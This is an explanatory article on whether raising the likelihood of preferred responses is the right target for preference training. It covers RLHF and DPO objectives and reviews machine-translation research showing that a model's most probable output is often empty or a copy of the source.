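# Is raising the likelihood of good responses the right target for alignment?

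## Sequence probability, sampling and preference training

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next in a passage of text. Developers first train it on a very large body of text. The trained model can continue almost any passage, including in ways they don't want, so they train it further to respond as people prefer. Many alignment methods use pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person or another model has judged one (the preferred response) better than the other (the dispreferred response). Training then makes the preferred response more probable relative to the dispreferred one.

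One way to check preference training is to measure how probable the preferred responses have become, and many papers report this. Research on machine translation gives a reason to distrust the measure, because the translations to which a model assigns the highest probability are often bad and sometimes empty. If chat models behave the same way, a rise in the probability of good responses might be weak evidence that the model now writes better ones. This matters in practice because some developers add terms to their training objective partly to keep that probability high.

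### The probability of a whole response

A response is a string of tokens $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ that closes with a special end marker. A model that predicts one token at a time also fixes a probability for the whole response to a prompt $x$, by the chain rule of probability:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Each factor is the model's probability for one token, given the prompt and all the tokens before it. The product is the sequence likelihood. It is usually an extremely small number, so people work with its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

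$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Every token has a probability of at most 1, so each additional token lowers the response's likelihood or leaves it unchanged. If each token has probability 0.8, a 10-token response has a likelihood of about 0.11 (a natural logarithm of −2.2), and a 100-token response has a likelihood of about 0.0000000002 (−22.3). The long response may be just as good, and the model assigns each of its tokens the same probability. Its likelihood is lower because there are far more possible long responses, so each gets a smaller share of the total probability.

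The usual correction is length normalisation. In its simplest form, as Stahlberg (2019), in *Neural Machine Translation*, sets it out, one divides the log-likelihood by the number of tokens:

$$S(y \mid x) = \frac{\log P(y \mid x)}{|y|}$$

Both responses above then score −0.22. Stahlberg also gives a variant with an adjustable exponent that controls how strongly length counts. Besides undoing this arithmetic, dividing by length partly compensates for a modelling error. Models tend to underestimate the likelihood of longer sentences, according to Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022) in *Calibrating Sequence likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*.

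The normalised score is no longer the log-probability of the response, so two responses with the same average can differ enormously in how often the model would produce them. This makes published curves harder to interpret. For example, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained some of their models on summed token log-likelihoods and others on averages, but reported averages for all of them.

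### From probabilities to text

The simplest way to generate a response is to draw each token at random from the model's probabilities, given the tokens before it, until the end marker comes up. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) calls this ancestral sampling. A response with a sequence likelihood of 0.3 will make up 30% of sampled responses on average.

Developers often adjust the token probabilities before sampling. A temperature $t$ raises each probability to the power $1/t$ and rescales the results so that they sum to 1, so a temperature below 1 favours tokens that were already probable. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens at each step. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced it as nucleus sampling in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*.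 They cut off the remaining tokens because, they argued, a model gives too much total probability to the tens of thousands of improbable tokens in its vocabulary, even though each one gets very little.

Shi and colleagues generated text with a temperature of 0.5 and a top-p threshold of 0.75. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, applying the temperature first changes them to about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The top token alone falls short of 0.75, so the top-p rule keeps the top two and rescales them to 0.74 and 0.26. The system can therefore never write a response with the third token at this step, even though the model gave that token a probability of 0.2 and the response still has a reasonably high sequence likelihood.

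The alternative to sampling is search, which aims to find the mode, the single most probable complete output. Checking every possible output is infeasible. Stahlberg points out that with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more possible translations of up to 20 words than atoms in the observable universe. Greedy search takes the most probable token at each step and cannot undo an early choice that leads to an improbable output. Beam search reduces that risk by keeping several partial outputs. At each step it extends each of them by every possible token, adds up the log-probabilities, and keeps a fixed number with the highest totals. It can still miss the mode, and can even return a less probable output than greedy search does.

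Translation systems have mostly used beam search, whereas chat models generally sample their responses. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 5 returns an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value, so developers cannot use those settings to push the model towards its most probable outputs.

### Training on examples and on preferences

Supervised fine-tuning is the alignment method most directly linked to likelihood. Developers collect example responses and minimise $-\log P(y \mid x)$ over them, which maximises their sequence likelihood. If a dataset had many good responses per prompt, the model could learn which are better from how often each appears. Most datasets contain only one per prompt, as Zhao and colleagues note, so the model learns that this response is plausible but gets no direct supervision on how the alternatives compare.

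Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) supplies that comparison. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the standard procedure. It starts from a model that has been through supervised fine-tuning. That model writes pairs of responses, and people mark which of each pair they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model $r(x,y)$, which gives each response a score, under the Bradley-Terry assumption that the chance of people preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

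$$\sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Finally they train the language model, written $\pi_\theta$, to solve

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of prompts and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model at the start of this stage. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses sampled from $\pi_\theta$. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they diverge, and $\beta$ sets how strongly divergence is penalized. The penalty keeps the model's outputs near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops the model from collapsing onto a few high-reward answers.

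The reward term is an average over responses that the model generates, so it has no particular response as a target. RLHF in this form optimizes the quality of samples, as measured by the reward model, by changing the likelihoods of responses.

The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

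The best model multiplies each response's old probability by the exponential of its reward over $\beta$, then divides by the sum of the results, $Z(x)$, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. This sum, called the partition function, covers every possible response. Estimating it therefore takes a great deal of computation, which makes the formula hard to use directly.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets around this. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

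$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it cancels. What remains contains only probabilities that a computer can calculate. Rafailov and colleagues therefore drop the separate reward model and train on these probabilities alone. Write $d(y)$ for how far the log-likelihood of a response has moved from its starting point:

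$$d(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

For a preferred response $y_w$ and a dispreferred response $y_l$ to the same prompt, the margin is $m = d(y_w) - d(y_l)$: how much further the log-likelihood of $y_w$ has moved than that of $y_l$. The DPO loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[-\log \sigma(\beta m)\big]$$

The average is over $\mathcal{D}$, now the set of labelled pairs, and $\sigma$ and $\beta$ are unchanged. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the KL constraint remains, but only implicitly, through the reference model.

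Each training step pushes $\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ up and $\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$ down, with more force on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. But the loss depends only on the margin between the two, so both likelihoods can fall while the loss improves, as long as the likelihood of $y_l$ falls further. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the likelihood of preferred responses while the loss improves.

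DPO is one of several direct alignment methods, which differ mainly in how the loss behaves once a pair is well separated. DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin widens, but by less and less. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) pushes the margin towards a fixed value and penalises an overshoot. A hinge loss goes flat once the preferred response leads by a set amount. The pairs used for training can be on-policy, meaning the responses come from the model being trained, or off-policy, meaning they come from other models or from people. A developer who reuses a public dataset normally gets off-policy pairs.

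### One good response, all good responses, and the average sample

"The model has become more likely to give good responses" can mean that the likelihood of a particular good response, such as a preferred response in a dataset, has risen. It can also mean that the total probability of all good responses has risen, including those nobody has written down. Used loosely, it can mean that expected quality, the average quality of responses sampled from the model, has risen.

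An invented example with four possible responses shows how these can differ. A and B are fully good (quality 1), C is mediocre (quality 0.5), and D is useless (quality 0).

| | A | B | C | D | Total for good responses (A + B) | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| More A, much less B | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
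| Less A, much more B | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.875 |
| Slightly more A, much less C | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.675 |

Suppose the dataset contains A as its preferred response. Training that raises A's probability from 0.30 to 0.40 lowers expected quality from 0.75 to 0.60, because B loses probability and D gains it. Training that lowers A's probability to 0.20 raises expected quality to 0.875. Judging training by A's probability alone would therefore be misleading in both cases. The total probability of good responses is not a reliable substitute for expected quality either. In the last row, that total rises by 0.05 but expected quality still falls, because most of the probability C lost went to D.

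The margin between the chosen and rejected responses is no safer as a target. Suppose an annotator compared two equally good responses, A and B, and happened to pick A. With $\beta = 1$ and the starting model as the reference, the move to "more A, much less B" cuts the DPO loss on that pair from 0.69 to 0.22, but the average sample gets worse. If the annotator instead picked A over D, the move to "less A, much more B" cuts the loss from 0.69 to 0.56, and the average sample improves even though A becomes less likely.

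The KL-penalised objective, with reward set equal to quality, gives a benchmark for these moves. With $\beta = 1$, its solution gives A and B about 0.37 each, C 0.22 and D 0.04, for an expected quality of 0.84. With $\beta = 0.25$, it gives A and B 0.47 each and leaves almost nothing for D, and expected quality rises to 0.97. A and B have equal shares in both cases because they started equal and earn the same reward. C loses probability in both cases, even though anyone comparing it with D would prefer it. The best available outcome can therefore include a lower likelihood for a preferred response.

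These arguments show only that the three quantities can diverge. How often they do in real training is an empirical question, and the likelihood of stored responses could still be a decent proxy most of the time. It is also the easiest to measure, since it takes one pass of the model over existing text, with no sampling or judging. Measuring expected quality requires fresh samples and a judge, and the average can hide rare harmful responses unless the quality scale penalizes them heavily. The total probability of good responses can't be calculated for most open-ended prompts, because nobody can list them all.

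### The argument from translation

The case against likelihood as a target runs as follows.

1. In machine translation, the outputs that a model rates most probable are often bad.
2. The same holds for the language models that developers align.
3. Alignment methods aim to raise the likelihood of preferred responses, or report it as a sign of success.
4. So these methods mismeasure the quality of what the models generate.

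The claim about translation is the best supported. Stahlberg's survey reports that searching more exhaustively for the most probable translation often produces a worse translation. Zhao and colleagues similarly report that, in summarisation and question answering, models trained to maximise likelihood often fail to rank their own outputs by quality.

It is much less clear whether aligned chat models share the problem. Translation is what Holtzman and colleagues call directed generation, where the input tightly limits the acceptable outputs, while many chat prompts leave far more freedom. Preference training may also fix the problem. Zhao and colleagues used beam search to produce several candidate outputs from a fine-tuned model, scored each for similarity to a reference text, and trained the model to give higher-scoring candidates higher sequence likelihoods. On four summarisation datasets,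 their best-performing loss raised scores for word overlap with human summaries by about 4% over fine-tuning alone, and the retrained models no longer needed length normalisation or a carefully chosen beam size. Word overlap is a crude measure of quality and the largest of these models had only 2 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to current systems. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) then developed the idea into an alignment method in *SLiC-HF* by applying it to human preferences. These researchers saw the mismatch between probability and quality as a reason to train on sequence likelihood, which is nearly the opposite of the argument's conclusion.

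The claim that alignment methods aim to make good responses more likely is true of some and only loosely true of others. Supervised fine-tuning maximises the likelihood of given responses. Shi and colleagues describe direct alignment methods as generally aiming to make better responses more likely, and they list Meta's Llama 3.1 and NVIDIA's Nemotron among the models whose developers added a likelihood term for preferred responses to the loss. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, which is widely used training software, records the log-probabilities of preferred and dispreferred responses during a run. But according to its documentation, DPO typically widens the margin between the two by making dispreferred responses less likely, without making preferred ones more likely. RLHF aims to raise the expected reward of sampled responses.

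The conclusion would not follow directly from the three premises even if they all held. The translation findings compare different outputs under one fixed model, whereas a training curve tracks the same response as the model changes. The conclusion could be true even if the translation findings were irrelevant to chat models. In the four-response case, the move to "more A, much less B" raises the likelihood of A but makes the average sample worse, even though A is then the most probable output and is as good as a response can be.

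## The most probable translation is often a bad one

Before neural networks became standard in machine translation, a more thorough search usually improved translations. A wider beam found outputs that the system scored higher, and those outputs tended to be better translations, though the gains shrank as the beam grew. In neural systems, widening the beam past a certain point still finds more probable outputs, but they are worse translations.

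Most of the older evidence uses BLEU, a score for how much a system's outputs overlap with human reference translations. For each $n$ from one to four, let $p_n$ be the share of $n$-word sequences in the outputs that also occur in the references. Let $c$ be the total length of the outputs and $r$ that of the references. Then

$$\mathrm{BLEU} = 100 \cdot \min\!\big(1,\, e^{\,1 - r/c}\big) \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

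The factor in the middle is the brevity penalty, which keeps a system from scoring well by producing only a few safe words. Outputs a third as long as the references keep at most 14% of the score they would otherwise get.

BLEU is crude, because a good translation can use different words from the reference. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (Ott, Auli and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a model that translated "election" into French as "choix" instead of the reference's "élection". The translation was valid, but the two nouns differ in gender, so later words also changed form and few word sequences matched the reference. A difference of a point or so is therefore weak evidence about quality, but some of the drops from wide beams are 20 points or more.

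### Wider beams and copied sentences

Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, varied the beam width on eight language pairs. For almost every pair, quality peaked at some width and then fell as the beam widened. The best width ranged from 4 for Czech to English to about 30 for English to Romanian. Ranking outputs by length-normalised likelihood raised the peak score for five of the eight pairs and moved the best width to between 30 and 50 for nearly all eight, but quality still dropped at larger widths. They attributed the drop mainly to wider beams returning shorter translations.

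Other groups also found that widening the beam eventually makes translations worse. *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures* (2017) reports that a beam of 3 beat greedy search by about 0.9 BLEU, but that very large beams did worse than moderate ones. *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018) gave the problem its usual name, the "beam search curse".

*Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) tested a beam width of 1,000 on a Russian-English system. BLEU fell by more than 20 points compared with a beam of 10. The outputs contained less than a third as many words as the references, and 37.3% of them were empty. The paper's proposed fix adds a bonus, tuned on data, to the score for every word in the output. At a beam of 1,000, this recovered 22 points, which put the system slightly above the uncorrected beam of 10 but still up to one BLEU point below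 the best corrected result at any width.

Short outputs can't fully explain the problem, because Ott and colleagues found a large drop in quality in a system that already ranked its outputs by length-normalised likelihood. On 500 English-French sentences, BLEU fell from 41.6 with a beam of 5 to 33.5 with a beam of 200. The model was also strong, since professional translators who compared its beam-5 outputs with human references preferred the model's version 46% of the time and the human's 42%.

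They traced much of the drop to errors in the training data. In 1.1% to 2.0% of the training pairs, the supposed translation was mostly a copy of the source sentence. Beam search returned such copies more often than they occurred in the data, and wider beams returned more of them. In English-French translation, copies made up 2.6% of outputs with greedy search and 3.5% with a beam of 20.

A copy can be more probable than a good translation because only its first few words are improbable. The first copied word is very improbable, since few training examples start that way, but after about three copied words the model predicts each further one almost with certainty. Suppose the first word of a 20-word copy has probability 0.01 and each later word 0.98. The whole copy then has a likelihood of about 0.007. A good translation whose words each have probability 0.7 has a likelihood of about 0.0008,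 less than an eighth of that. Greedy search never finds the copy, because it would have to begin with a word of probability 0.01. A wide beam keeps that word as one of many candidates, and the copy later becomes the most probable of them.

To check that copies were the cause, Ott and colleagues took a small English-German dataset with no copies in it and replaced some of the translations with the source sentence. Replacing just 1% lowered BLEU by 3.3 points at a beam of 20. Replacing 10% more than halved the score at every beam width except greedy search. With the clean data, BLEU rose as the beam widened. On the full, noisy dataset, they removed most of the drop by filtering the training pairs and by discarding outputs that overlapped too much with the source.

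*Language-Informed Beam Search Decoding for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2024) describes a similar failure in multilingual translation. Wider beams more often produced output in the wrong language, which lowered BLEU. When a French-to-German translation came out in French, it was usually close to a copy of the source.

Likelihood is still useful for choosing a translation. Ott and colleagues also collected ten extra human translations for each of the 500 sentences and scored outputs against whichever reference matched best. The average random sample from the English-French model scored 39.1. The most probable of 200 samples scored 64.1, and the top output from a beam of 5 scored 70.2. Widening the beam to 200 lowered the score to 61.0, which was still far better than a typical sample.

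They found the same rise and fall when they drew up to 10,000 samples per sentence and kept the most probable one. As the number of samples grew, the likelihood of the chosen translation kept rising, but its BLEU eventually fell. The translations barely got shorter, with the brevity penalty moving only from 0.975 to 0.966 between 300 and 10,000 samples. Among samples for four test sentences, translations with high BLEU all had high likelihood, whereas those with low BLEU had likelihoods across the whole range. Some of the most probable samples were copies of the source with BLEU near zero. In this model, high likelihood was close to necessary for a good match with the reference, but not sufficient.

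### Finding the true mode

Beam search is approximate, so these experiments don't show what the single most probable translation, the mode, looks like. Wide beams might return bad outputs even though the mode is fine. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) settled this in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* by finding the mode exactly.

Their method relies on the fact that the log-likelihood of a partial translation can only fall as it gets longer. It works as follows:

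1. Run ordinary beam search and record the log-likelihood of its output. The mode must score at least this high.
2. Build translations one token at a time, following a single path as deep as it will go before backing up to try another (depth-first search).
3. Abandon any path as soon as its log-likelihood drops below the recorded value, since no continuation can bring it back up.
4. Whenever a complete translation beats the recorded value, record the new value instead.

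Suppose beam search returns a translation with a log-likelihood of −9. The exact search tries the end marker first at each step, so the first complete translation it checks is the empty one. If that has a log-likelihood of −7.5, the search can now drop every path that falls below −7.5, instead of only those below −9. When no paths remain, the best complete translation found is certain to be the mode. Pruning makes the search feasible, but it is still too slow for practical use.

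Stahlberg and Byrne used exact search, which always finds the model's most probable translation, to translate 2,169 sentences from English to German. The sentences came from a standard test set of news text, and the model was a Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. Exact search scored 2.1 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. Two approximate methods, greedy search and beam search with a beam of 10, scored 29.3 and 30.3. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty.

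The beam of 10 did well only because it missed the mode, the most probable translation, for 57.7% of sentences. The mode was empty for 51.8% of all sentences, and the beam missed all of these because it never returned an empty output. The empty translation is complete after one token and its score then stays fixed, while unfinished translations start with higher scores and lose probability with each added token. If ten or more unfinished translations score higher at an early step, a beam of 10 drops the empty one, even though all of them will end up below it. Widening the beam to 100 made the search ten times slower and still missed the mode for 53.6% of sentences.

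The problem was not specific to one type of network:

| Model | BLEU with beam 10 | Beam 10 misses the mode | Mode is empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (recurrent network) | 28.6 | 58.4% | 47.7% |
| SliceNet (convolutional network) | 28.8 | 46.0% | 41.2% |
| Transformer, base size | 30.3 | 57.7% | 51.8% |
| Transformer, big | 31.7 | 32.1% | 25.8% |

Four models are too few to show whether the problem fades as models improve. The best translator, the big Transformer, had the fewest empty modes, but the base Transformer had more than the two models it outperformed. The big Transformer also came from a highly optimised competition entry, so it differed from the base model in more than size.

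Sentence length mattered a great deal. For source sentences of more than 40 tokens, the mode was empty almost every time.

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, later repeated the exact search with a different model, translating from Chinese to English. The mode was empty for 57.7% of sentences, and again more often for long ones. The model gave the empty translation a lower probability for longer sentences, but the probability of each good translation fell faster, so the empty one became the mode more often. Yoshida and colleagues take this as evidence that a model can have empty modes without being badly trained, though there are competing explanations for why empty modes occur.

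### How much of the problem is length

If the only problem is that the most probable outputs are too short, controlling for length should fix it. Stahlberg and Byrne tested this in three ways. Searching with a length constraint is much slower because the search can abandon fewer paths, so they gave up on any sentence that took more than a day on one processor.

They first required the translation to be at least a quarter as long as the source sentence, which rules out the empty output. The search finished for 73.0% of the sentences. Many of the resulting translations were still far too short, clustering between 0.3 and 0.5 times the length of the source. So the model was biased towards short outputs in general, not just the empty one.

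Next they fixed the exact length of the translation. On the 48.3% of sentences for which they report this test, beam search with a beam of 10 scored 37.0 BLEU, and so did exact search for the most probable translation of the same length as the beam's output. Exact search scored 37.9 when they set the length to that of the human reference. So among translations of a sensible length, the most probable one scored as well as beam search's output.

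Yoshida and colleagues looked at such translations directly and reached a similar conclusion. The most probable translation of a given length was nearly always fluent and relevant to the source, if that length allowed a complete sentence. Because the search takes so much computation, they only searched up to 12 tokens, which is shorter than most sentences in news text.

The third test ranked translations by length-normalised likelihood. The original pruning rule fails here, because a normalised score can go up as a translation gets longer. Stahlberg and Byrne therefore kept a separate threshold for each possible length $k$:

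$$\gamma_k = (k+1)\, \frac{\log P(y_{\mathrm{beam}} \mid x)}{|y_{\mathrm{beam}}| + 1}$$

This is the log-likelihood that a translation of length $k$ needs in order to match the per-token average of the beam search output $y_{\mathrm{beam}}$. (The added 1s avoid division by zero.) The search finds the best translation at each length and then picks the one with the highest normalised score. The BLEU scores on the same 48.3% of sentences were:

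| Search | Plain likelihood | Length-normalised likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Beam 10 | 37.0 | 36.3 |
| Beam 30 | 36.7 | 36.3 |
| Exact | 27.2 | 36.4 |

With plain likelihood, exact search lost almost 10 points. Its outputs had a length ratio of 0.74, which gives a brevity penalty of about 0.70, enough on its own to lower a score of 37.0 to about 26. So nearly all of the loss came from missing text, and the remaining words matched the references about as well as before.

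Length normalisation recovered most of this loss, but exact search still scored 0.6 points below the plain beam of 10. Stahlberg and Byrne conclude that normalisation does not fix the problem with the model. The table supports a narrower conclusion, because a beam of 10 also lost 0.7 points when it used the normalised score. The shortfall therefore seems to come from the scoring rule, and searching more thoroughly under that rule did no harm.

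Length may not explain everything, for two reasons. First, the sentences for which the search finished are probably the shorter and easier ones, since a beam of 10 scored 37.0 on them and 30.3 on the full test set. Long sentences, for which the most probable translation is most often empty, are therefore likely underrepresented. Second, length normalisation does not protect against copies of the source sentence, which are about as long as a real translation and have very high per-token probabilities.

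### Translation by large language models

Nearly all of these results are from 2019 or earlier, and they come from models that learned only from pairs of translated sentences. Leading translation systems are now often large language models, which learn from general text first and then adapt to translation with relatively little data. It isn't obvious that they have the same problem.

*Salute the Classic* (2024) revisited Koehn and Knowles's challenges by training Llama 2 models to translate from German to English, and suggests that the beam search problem may not apply to large language models. A beam of 5 scored 41.6 BLEU, and sampling at a temperature of 0.1 scored 39.2. The gap was smaller on COMET, a neural network trained to predict human ratings of translations, at 83.9 against 83.5. But the experiment is too limited to show that the problem has gone away, because most older systems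 also worked well with a beam of 5 and had trouble only with wider beams, which the experiment did not include.

In *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation*, Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza (2026) used NLLB-200, a dedicated translation model, to translate from English into 124 languages with beam sizes of 1, 3, 5 and 7. They went no wider because of the earlier findings. About half of the languages benefited from a beam size of 7, so some widening is still useful.

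They also tried to predict the gains from a wider beam, using the source language, the amount of text available in the target language and several of its properties. These factors explained 53% of the variation in how much more probable the outputs became, but only 9% of the variation in how much closer they came to the reference. The two figures would probably be closer if extra probability reliably brought extra quality, although noise in the quality measure could explain part of the gap. For Tower+ 9B, a large language model adapted for translation, their main analysis covers the gain in probability but not in quality.

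Wrong-language outputs may persist. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) tested Command R, a chat model, on prompts that call for a response in another language. For non-Indo-European languages, the pass rate on a line-by-line check for the right language fell from 73.9% with greedy search to 65.6% with a beam of 10. The parallel with translation is only partial, because these prompts were not translation tasks and beam search at its best setting still did better than top-p sampling at its best.

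The most direct evidence on translation is from Wu, Lei and Monz (2025), in *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs*. Using a 7-billion-parameter model from Tower, a family of large language models specialised for translation, they compared beam search with a beam of 5 to drawing several samples and keeping the one that a trained quality estimator scored highest. Choosing from as few as 10 samples beat beam search on COMET, a different metric from the one used to choose the sample. The model could therefore produce better translations than its highly probable ones within a few tries, as long as they were selected by something other than likelihood.

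Wu and colleagues did not try exact search, or beams of around 200, which they thought would take too much compute. Yoshida and colleagues did run exact search on large language models, but with general instructions rather than translation. So it is still unknown whether very wide beams would ruin translations by today's models. The nearest recent test is on reasoning problems. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) found that beam search guided by the model's own probabilities gave no benefit at any width.

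Wu and colleagues compared the average token log-likelihood that Tower models gave to existing English-German translations with scores from expert translators. The rank correlation was between about 0.52 and 0.54, depending on how much fine-tuning the model had received. If both measures followed a normal distribution, the more probable of two randomly chosen translations would be the better one about two times in three. Going from 7 to 13 billion parameters improved the translations but hardly changed the correlation.

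This figure comes mostly from comparing translations of different sentences, so it may partly reflect that some sentences are easier to translate. Searching for the most probable output requires likelihood to correctly rank different translations of the same sentence, and a model could do well on the first task and badly on the second. That may be why likelihood can look like a respectable estimator of quality while the most probable output can still be a poor choice. On estimating quality, *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation* (2025) cites earlier work in which the best signals from inside a translation model rivalled trained estimators.

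Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026), in *When is more search useful?*, found that likelihood also helps predict which translations have room for improvement. For each sentence, they drew 1,024 candidate translations from each of four small models, three Qwen3 and one Tower+, and measured how much the final choice improved as the pool grew from one candidate to all 1,024.

Sentences whose greedy translation had a low average token probability tended to gain the most. The correlation was between 0.55 and 0.66 when the selection rule picked the candidate most similar to the others, and between 0.33 and 0.42 when it used a separate quality estimator. The first rule measured similarity with COMET, which was also used to grade the final translations, so the higher figures may be somewhat inflated. Even with the lower correlations, a low probability is a useful sign that the greedy translation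 can be improved.

Training can also strengthen the link between likelihood and quality. Wu and colleagues took about 2,000 English sentences, collected 16 candidate translations of each into every target language, and scored the candidates with a trained quality estimator. They then trained the Tower and ALMA models to increase the correlation between the candidates' log-likelihoods and their quality scores, with an additional term that raised the likelihood of the best candidate. Zhao and colleagues had earlier done something similar for summarisation.

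After retraining, beam search with a beam of 5 did about as well on COMET as choosing the best of 100 samples. In a blind comparison of 200 English-Chinese translations, human raters scored the retrained model's version higher in 106 cases and lower in 32. For English to Russian, the figures were 93 and 44.

Wu and colleagues also tried only raising the likelihood of the best candidates, using ordinary supervised fine-tuning. They started from the same Tower model and chose the candidates with the same estimator. Average scores on three quality metrics changed by between −0.3 and +0.3 points, whereas training on the correlation across all the candidates raised them by 1.2 to 3.5 points.

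## Why the most probable output can be bad when typical samples are not

The most probable translation was empty for about half of the sentences that Stahlberg and Byrne tested, yet sampling from translation models almost never produces an empty output. This can happen because the most probable output only has to be more probable than any other single output. Suppose a model gives 1% of its probability to the empty output and spreads the remaining 99% evenly over 1,000 good translations. Each good translation gets 0.099%, so the empty output is about ten times as probable as any one of them, but 99% of samples are good translations.

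An explanation of bad modes therefore has to cover why no single good output gets much probability and why a bad output gets any. Researchers have offered four explanations, which can all be true at once. Good outputs may each get little probability because models spread it very thinly, and because tasks with many valid answers make them do so. The bad output may get its probability from rare noise in the training data or from side effects of the training method.

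### Models spread probability over many outputs

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argue that the mode represents a translation model poorly because the model hardly ever produces it. (MAP, or maximum a posteriori, decoding means searching for the mode.) They trained Transformers to translate English to and from German, Nepali and Sinhala. For each test sentence, they drew 1,000 random samples and added up the probabilities of the distinct translations among them. The total is the share of the model's probability that the samples covered.

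On sentences held out of the training data, 1,000 samples covered between 16.4% and 57.8% of the model's probability on average, depending on the language pair. On standard test sets they covered 6.9% to 9.1% for English and German, and 0.2% to 0.9% for Nepali and Sinhala, which had far less training data. For more than 40% of the English-German test sentences, no translation came up twice in 1,000 samples.

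Beam search outputs were also rare among the samples. On the English-German test sets, the 1,000 samples included the beam search translation for fewer than half of the sentences. For Nepali and Sinhala, they included it for only 4.8% to 8.4%. Empty translations were rarer still, appearing at least once for 2.8% to 33.3% of test sentences, depending on the language pair. When they did appear, they made up about 1.2 of the 1,000 samples, so even at the top of that range only about one sample in 2,500 was empty.

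The samples also resembled human translations fairly well in length, word choice and word order, while beam search outputs resembled them less and were usually too short. Eikema and Aziz conclude that the models had learned a good deal about translation, and that searching for the most probable translation causes many of the faults that people had blamed on the models.

But samples that look right on average can still be poor translations individually. Eikema and Aziz scored outputs with METEOR, which measures overlap with a reference translation and suits single sentences better than BLEU does. The table gives averages over language directions. Minimum Bayes risk decoding, explained below, picks one of 30 samples without seeing the reference. The last column shows the score of the best of the 30, chosen using the reference.

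| Test sentences | Beam search | Single sample | Minimum Bayes risk | Best of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, held-out training data | 23.1 | 18.6 | 22.7 | 26.0 |
| Nepali and Sinhala, held-out training data | 32.6 | 29.5 | 34.0 | 39.1 |
| German, standard test set | 37.1 | 23.6 | 34.4 | 38.3 |
| Nepali and Sinhala, standard test set | 24.3 | 21.8 | 26.0 | 28.9 |

Single samples scored below beam search in every case except English to Sinhala on its standard test set, where they tied. The gap was widest for English to German on the standard test set (20.5 against 34.9). So a typical sample is much better than an empty translation but usually worse than the output of a moderate beam. This fits Ott and colleagues' finding that quality rises with likelihood except near the top of the range.

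A thin spread of probability explains how a decent translation model can have a bad mode, but not why the mode is so often empty. Eikema and Aziz go too far in calling the mode "essentially arbitrary". If modes were arbitrary picks from a set of mostly decent translations, most would be decent, but a large share are empty.

### Tasks with more valid answers have worse modes

How thinly a model spreads its probability depends partly on the task. Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022), in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, compared translation with grammatical error correction, where a model rewrites a sentence to remove its mistakes. Most sentences have many acceptable translations but only a few sensible corrections. To measure this, they took sentences for which several people had each written an answer and computed

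$$u = \frac{\text{average edit distance between two answers}}{\text{average length of an answer}}$$

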